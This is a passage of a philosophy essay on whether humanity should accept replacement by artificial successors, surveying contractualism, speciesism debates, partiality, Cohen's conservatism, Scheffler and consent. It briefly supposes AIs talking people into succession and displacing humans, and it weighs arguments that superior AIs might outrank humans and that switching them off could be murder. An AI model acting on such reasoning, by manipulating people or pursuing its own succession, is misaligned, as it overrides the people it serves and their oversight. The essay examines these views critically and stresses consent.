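Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approached the question through contractualism in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argues that the loss of future lives doesn't make extinction wrong, because people who are never born can't object to anything. She also argues that the loss of civilisation doesn't make it wrong in itself. In her view, extinction would be wrong only because of the pain, early death and distress it caused people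 who do exist.

A voluntary and comfortable decline might cause little of this, so contractualists would have less reason to condemn Shiller's proposal than a massacre. They would still have to consider how much the thought of humanity ending would distress some people. Contractualism also gives no reason to replace humanity, because artificial minds that nobody builds can't complain about not being built.

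Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons to want humanity to continue. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, a purpose artificial minds could serve better than humans. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

If humanity has this kind of value, greater happiness elsewhere doesn't automatically make up for its loss. If a museum could get a slightly better painting only by having a Rembrandt burned, it would have good reason to refuse. Hong notes that several philosophers, including G. A. Cohen, have argued that we can have reason to protect valuable things from being replaced by something even more valuable.

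This is the best answer to Shiller's question about what in humans is irreplaceable. He looks for a quality that humans have and artificial minds couldn't have, and finds only naturalness. But destroying the Rembrandt would be a loss even if it had no quality that other paintings lack. That loss might well be justified to save a child, though, and the answer's weakness is that it doesn't determine how much humanity's value should count against billions of happier lives.

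It is also unclear what people would have to preserve. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns returned to Frick's paper and quoted a case in which humans continue to exist but each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

If he is right, the small communities that Shiller would allow might preserve the species but little of what makes it valuable. To preserve that value, they would also need to pass on their languages, arts and knowledge, and have some say over their own future. The 100 million people in the invented example could probably pass on their culture, since much smaller countries have universities and orchestras. Their say over their future would depend on the artificial minds that controlled the other 99% of the resources.

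## Is preferring human beings a prejudice?

Many people would want humanity to continue even if happier minds could take its place. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias. When Elon Musk expressed a similar preference, Larry Page accused him of speciesism, a charge that comes from a debate about animals. If they are right, wanting the future to belong to humans is a prejudice similar to a racist's wish to keep his street white.

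### From animals to machines

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word *speciesism*, which *Science and Speciesism* credits Richard Ryder with coining in the 1970s. Singer uses it for a bias in favour of one's own species and against members of others. His argument begins with equality among humans. People differ in intelligence and strength, yet few would say that a clever woman's toothache matters more than a dull woman's. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer says that human equality is a rule about how we should treat people, not a claim that they have equal abilities.

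Singer applies the same rule to animals. If low intelligence doesn't make a person's pain less important, it doesn't make a pig's less important either. In his view, comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. He still thinks it is usually worse to kill a person than an animal, because persons are rational and self-aware, but he objects to giving species as the reason.

The same argument extends easily to AI. If a being's species doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the being is made of carbon or silicon. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) describes a thought experiment that the ethicist Julian Savulescu uses to support this extension. If we discovered that half of all people had always been silicon-based, we probably wouldn't be very bothered. Savulescu concludes that species membership can't be what we care about.

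Grau replies that when people call someone a human being, they are usually applying an everyday concept much older than genetics, rather than thinking of a genetic code. The silicon people would still fall under that concept. He seems right, so the example shows that what someone is made of doesn't matter much. We can learn less from it about AIs, which were never children and haven't lived among us as neighbours.

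Singer's principle doesn't by itself support succession. It requires people to count an AI's interests equally, if the AI has any, but they can do that without letting AI replace humanity. The argument that humans should let AI replace them needs a further premise, such as the total view.

### Williams's aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. His earlier view was closer to Singer's. According to *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he thought then that belonging to the human species had no special moral significance in itself.

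Williams argues that someone who puts humans first need only be claiming that humans matter to us. Critics of speciesism often assume that such a person must also believe humans have some special importance in the universe. Williams denies that anything has such importance, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could matter or fail to matter.

The critics can answer that a preference without a reason is a prejudice. Singer would replace "she is human" with reasons such as "she is rational" or "she is aware of herself". Williams asks why these are better reasons. If they count because we value rationality and self-awareness, then being human should count as well, because we also value human beings. If they count because it is better for the universe to contain rational beings, the argument relies on cosmic importance again. When we hear that people are trapped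 in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking about their mental abilities.

Williams also thinks that racism differs from preferring humans. Few racists have thought it enough to say "he's black". When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. People who favour humans don't seem to rely on such claims. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced, since a critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that nobody can give reasons for it.

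He then imagines that benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species. People already have this loyalty but rarely need to mention it, because no other creature on Earth can argue with them.

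In a harsher version, the aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams doubts that people who want to rise above all human prejudice could confidently object, since their reluctance might be another self-serving prejudice. He writes that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Williams's aliens closely resemble Faggella's worthy successor. The example suggests that someone could agree that a successor was admirable and still oppose it. Williams says there is a lot to loathe about human beings, but he doesn't include their loyalty to each other.

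### Singer and Savulescu reply

Singer answered Williams, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the case, he says, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species, as we should other tribal instincts.

This is consistent, but it depends on knowing that the judge is right. Williams tells us so in his story, but real people would have only the word of the aliens, or of an AI and the company that built it. They could accept Singer's principle and still refuse, on the grounds that a demand for their own extinction is good evidence that someone has made a mistake.

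Savulescu disputes the contrast with racism. He argues that racists happen to have given bad reasons for favouring white people, but they could have done so without giving any. If "they matter more to us" is enough to justify favouring humans, he sees no clear reason why it wouldn't also justify favouring white people. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that for many people concern for humanity is at least as basic as any value they could use to justify it.

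That explains why the preference is hard to justify, but it doesn't show that the preference is acceptable. A racist's loyalty may feel just as basic to him. Savulescu therefore has the stronger argument in this exchange. A philosophy teacher's notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise the remaining question of what makes some group loyalties acceptable and others not.

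Part of Williams's answer is that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. With pigs, that is the only question. This is a real difference between racism and favouring humans over animals, but it doesn't apply to favouring humans over an AI that can argue its own case. Williams accepts the same point about his aliens, and says that anyone who thought only about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the situation. Humans could still take their own side, but they would owe the other side an explanation.

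Savulescu also allows people to resist aliens who want to kill them, but on grounds of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right. Savulescu seems willing to accept that it could not be. He writes that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

### Siding with our own

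Many people who reject succession think of humanity much as they think of their families. They wouldn't have their relatives killed or sterilised so that kinder, cleverer and happier strangers could replace them, but they don't claim that their relatives are better than anyone else's. A mother can put her own children first and expect other parents to do the same.

*Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) examines whether this kind of partiality can extend to a whole species. Suppose you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or your brother on the other. Most people think you may save your brother. But you couldn't excuse leaving the two to drown by saying that the third person shared your race or sex. Partiality is therefore reasonable only if it comes from a relationship that is valuable in some way.

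A person's relationship with eight billion strangers is not much like a relationship with a brother, but Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans share a biological and cultural history, during which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. They test this idea with two hypothetical cases involving fires.

Pugh and colleagues imagine two fires in which you can save either a human or a benevolent alien with all the mental abilities of a person. In the first, the human is permanently unconscious, and they think you should save the alien, so being human can't be what matters most. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may save the human. This is a notable concession, since Savulescu is one of the three. But they think partiality for humanity gives only weak reasons, which apply after people have met their stricter duties to all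 persons, human or not. They also say their account needs more defence.

Even a weak reason might be enough to refuse replacement, though, because of a difference between the two situations. The alien in the fire exists and will die if you save the human. Artificial minds that nobody has built don't lose anything if they are never built. A man might need a very good excuse to let a thousand strangers drown for his brother's sake, but he needs hardly any excuse for not creating a thousand strangers. (On the total view he does need one.)

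Artificial minds could also come to share a history with us. Language models already learn from what people have written, and after a few centuries of living and working together, humans and AIs would have much in common. Adoptive parents love children they aren't related to. Someone might reasonably want to meet an artificial successor before deciding whether to welcome it, to see whether watching it learn and play moved her the way watching a child does. Others say they feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time. Partiality is a better reason to protect living people and their grandchildren than to preserve the species forever.

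Strong feelings aren't enough to justify partiality, since people also have an urge to hurt their rivals, which most rightly resist. Partiality also needs limits. If humans may favour their own kind without restriction, so may AIs, and the more powerful side will win. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not rob the neighbours to make them rich. Within such limits, people may oppose replacement out of partiality, but they don't have to, and a couple who would rather raise an artificial child wouldn't be doing anything wrong.

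### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that people can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them.

Pugh and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful pyramid at Giza, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. Someone who values that particular pyramid has a reason to refuse. Similarly, a family might keep a shabby dining table because a grandfather built it, even though it could buy a better one.

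Cohen thought both reasons applied to humanity, because humans are valuable creatures and they are also us. He would not even want to remove all of our bad traits, such as envy, because he thought some of them were part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. His argument resembles the one against burning a Rembrandt for a slightly better painting, but it also appeals to our personal attachment to what would be replaced.

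Artificial descendants could not satisfy this reason by being better than us, since Cohen's view is about cases in which the replacement is better. They might satisfy it by developing gradually from humanity. An earlier paper, *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013), argues that his view doesn't rule out improving humans in general, and may favour changes that preserve what is valuable about them. It might, however, limit how people make the changes. For example, a woman who lives for 300 years and keeps her memory and sense of humour preserves much of what is valuable about her, which a robot that moves into her house after her death does not.

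Cohen's bias also gives no reason to avoid creating artificial minds alongside humans. Once those minds existed and were valuable, it would favor preserving them too.

Critics suspect that this is just status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we happen to have. If history had gone differently, Cohen's followers would presumably be defending some other species just as devotedly. That doesn't refute them. A woman who had married a different man would be devoted to him instead, but that doesn't make her devotion to her actual husband a mistake. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways to justify preserving existing things. He finds problems with two and prefers the third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name suggests a parallel with the person-affecting view, with objects in place of people.

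Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the loss, though he thought people should still mourn what they had given up. His view therefore gives a reason against replacement but doesn't rule it out if the successors would be sufficiently better. He did not specify how large the gain must be.

### The people who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after we die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects most people would be deeply upset and would lose interest in many of the things they now do. For instance, they would find it hard to see the point of starting a long search for a cancer treatment.

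The asteroid kills people, so grief for them could explain the reaction. Scheffler also uses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody dies early, but he thinks people would probably still despair. If so, we care about the survival of people who don't exist yet, and in some ways depend on it more than on our own survival.

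The infertile world is much like Shiller's peaceful extinction, except that Shiller's last humans would have artificial descendants. Whether this would comfort them probably depends on what they care about. A mathematician might be content for AIs to finish her proof, and a novelist could hope for artificial readers. But a cancer researcher would have no future patients, and a machine that spoke perfect Welsh might not console someone who wanted her great-grandchildren to speak it. Artificial successors could therefore preserve part of what gives people's work its point, particularly if they continued projects that humans had begun.

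Scheffler relies on a guess about how people would feel, and some might carry on making music and looking after their friends as enthusiastically as before. A distant end evidently bothers people much less than a near one. Nearly everyone already accepts that humanity will end some day, and few worry about it. Audiences laugh when a boy in *Annie Hall*, a film Scheffler discusses, stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding.

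His argument gives living people a strong reason not to want humanity to end soon. But it doesn't rule out succession in a distant future where people had come to see artificial minds as their heirs, because the last humans would not feel that their work had lost its point.

### Granting AI full moral status

None of these reasons for keeping humanity requires denying that AI has moral status. A family can refuse to give its home to a larger, happier family without denying that the other family's members are people. Similarly, humans could accept that some AIs had full moral status, protect them from being killed or enslaved, and still refuse to be replaced by them.

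Page blurred this distinction when he called Musk a speciesist. A speciesist in Singer's sense gives an AI's interests less weight merely because it is not human. Someone who gives those interests equal weight can still want humans to have a future, just as a Basque can want Basque culture to survive without thinking less of Spaniards.

Refusing would be harder if AIs had a higher moral status than humans. Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and Grau quotes him as accepting that, on his view, smarter people have more of a right to live. An AI far smarter than any human might then have a stronger claim to scarce resources than we do. People who defend human priority by pointing to human intelligence would find this argument especially hard to answer, because they already accept a standard that would rank such an AI above us. Williams avoids this problem because he doesn't base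 human priority on intelligence.

Even if an AI could have a higher moral status than humans, nobody has a duty to create one. If such AIs' needs would take precedence over ours, we can avoid the conflict by not creating them. Once they exist, though, switching them off might be murder. People who take the moral status of AI seriously therefore have more reason than others to decide what they want before anyone builds such minds.

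Preferring humans doesn't entitle people to treat AIs badly. Williams thought critics of speciesism were often right about particular ways of treating animals, even though he rejected their theory. If AIs can suffer, people who refuse to be replaced by them would still have to give them decent lives, which might mean building fewer of them.

### Who could choose it for everyone?

Finally, even if succession would be good, imposing it could still be wrong. An operation can be good for a patient and still be wrong if the surgeon performs it without her consent. Succession would need something like the consent of everyone alive, and eight billion people will never all agree to it.

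A majority vote wouldn't be enough to justify replacing humanity. Voters can decide on taxes, but they can't make it acceptable to kill a minority who want to live. People also have some claim not to be displaced by legal means, such as AIs outbidding them for land and food, since they would not have agreed to that either.

Succession by free individual choice, as Shiller proposes, avoids most of these objections, but it would be complete only if everyone agreed. Their agreement would also have to be free and informed. It would mean little if they had no other way to earn a living, or if the AIs that stood to gain had talked them into it.

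Free choices can still add up to a result that nobody chose. If enough parents raise their children in a more useful language, the last speakers of the parents' own language will have no one to talk to. Something similar could happen to the last people who want to live among humans. No one would have violated their rights, but a society that saw this coming could reasonably try to prevent it, as some governments support small languages.

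Advocates of succession can reply that no generation asks permission. Parents don't ask their children whether they want to be born, and nobody in 1800 agreed to today's world. Many of our ancestors would have hated it, but few people think this gave them a right to prevent it.

The reply works well against anyone who thinks the living may dictate the distant future, but it is weaker as a defence of succession. We can't ask the dead or the unborn, but we can ask the people whom succession would affect in their own lifetimes. Ordinary children also take over from parents who would grow old anyway, and they can undo most of what their parents did, whereas a complete handover to AI might be permanent.

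Refusing a successor is easier to reverse than accepting one, because people who decline in 2100 can still accept in 2200, when they may know far more about whether it is conscious and what it cares about. Humanity might destroy itself in the meantime, and on the total view each year of delay loses a year of the successors' happiness. But if artificial minds might last for millions of years, a century of delay would lose only a small part of the future that believers in succession hope for. A permanent ban would be harder to defend, because it would make the choice for later generations, as a handover would.

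The people best placed to choose a successor now are those who build AI, and no electorate has given them that authority. Guests at Faggella's symposium could sincerely, and even correctly, believe that a worthy successor would be better than humanity. They would still need to persuade other people before acting on that belief, and to accommodate those who still disagreed.
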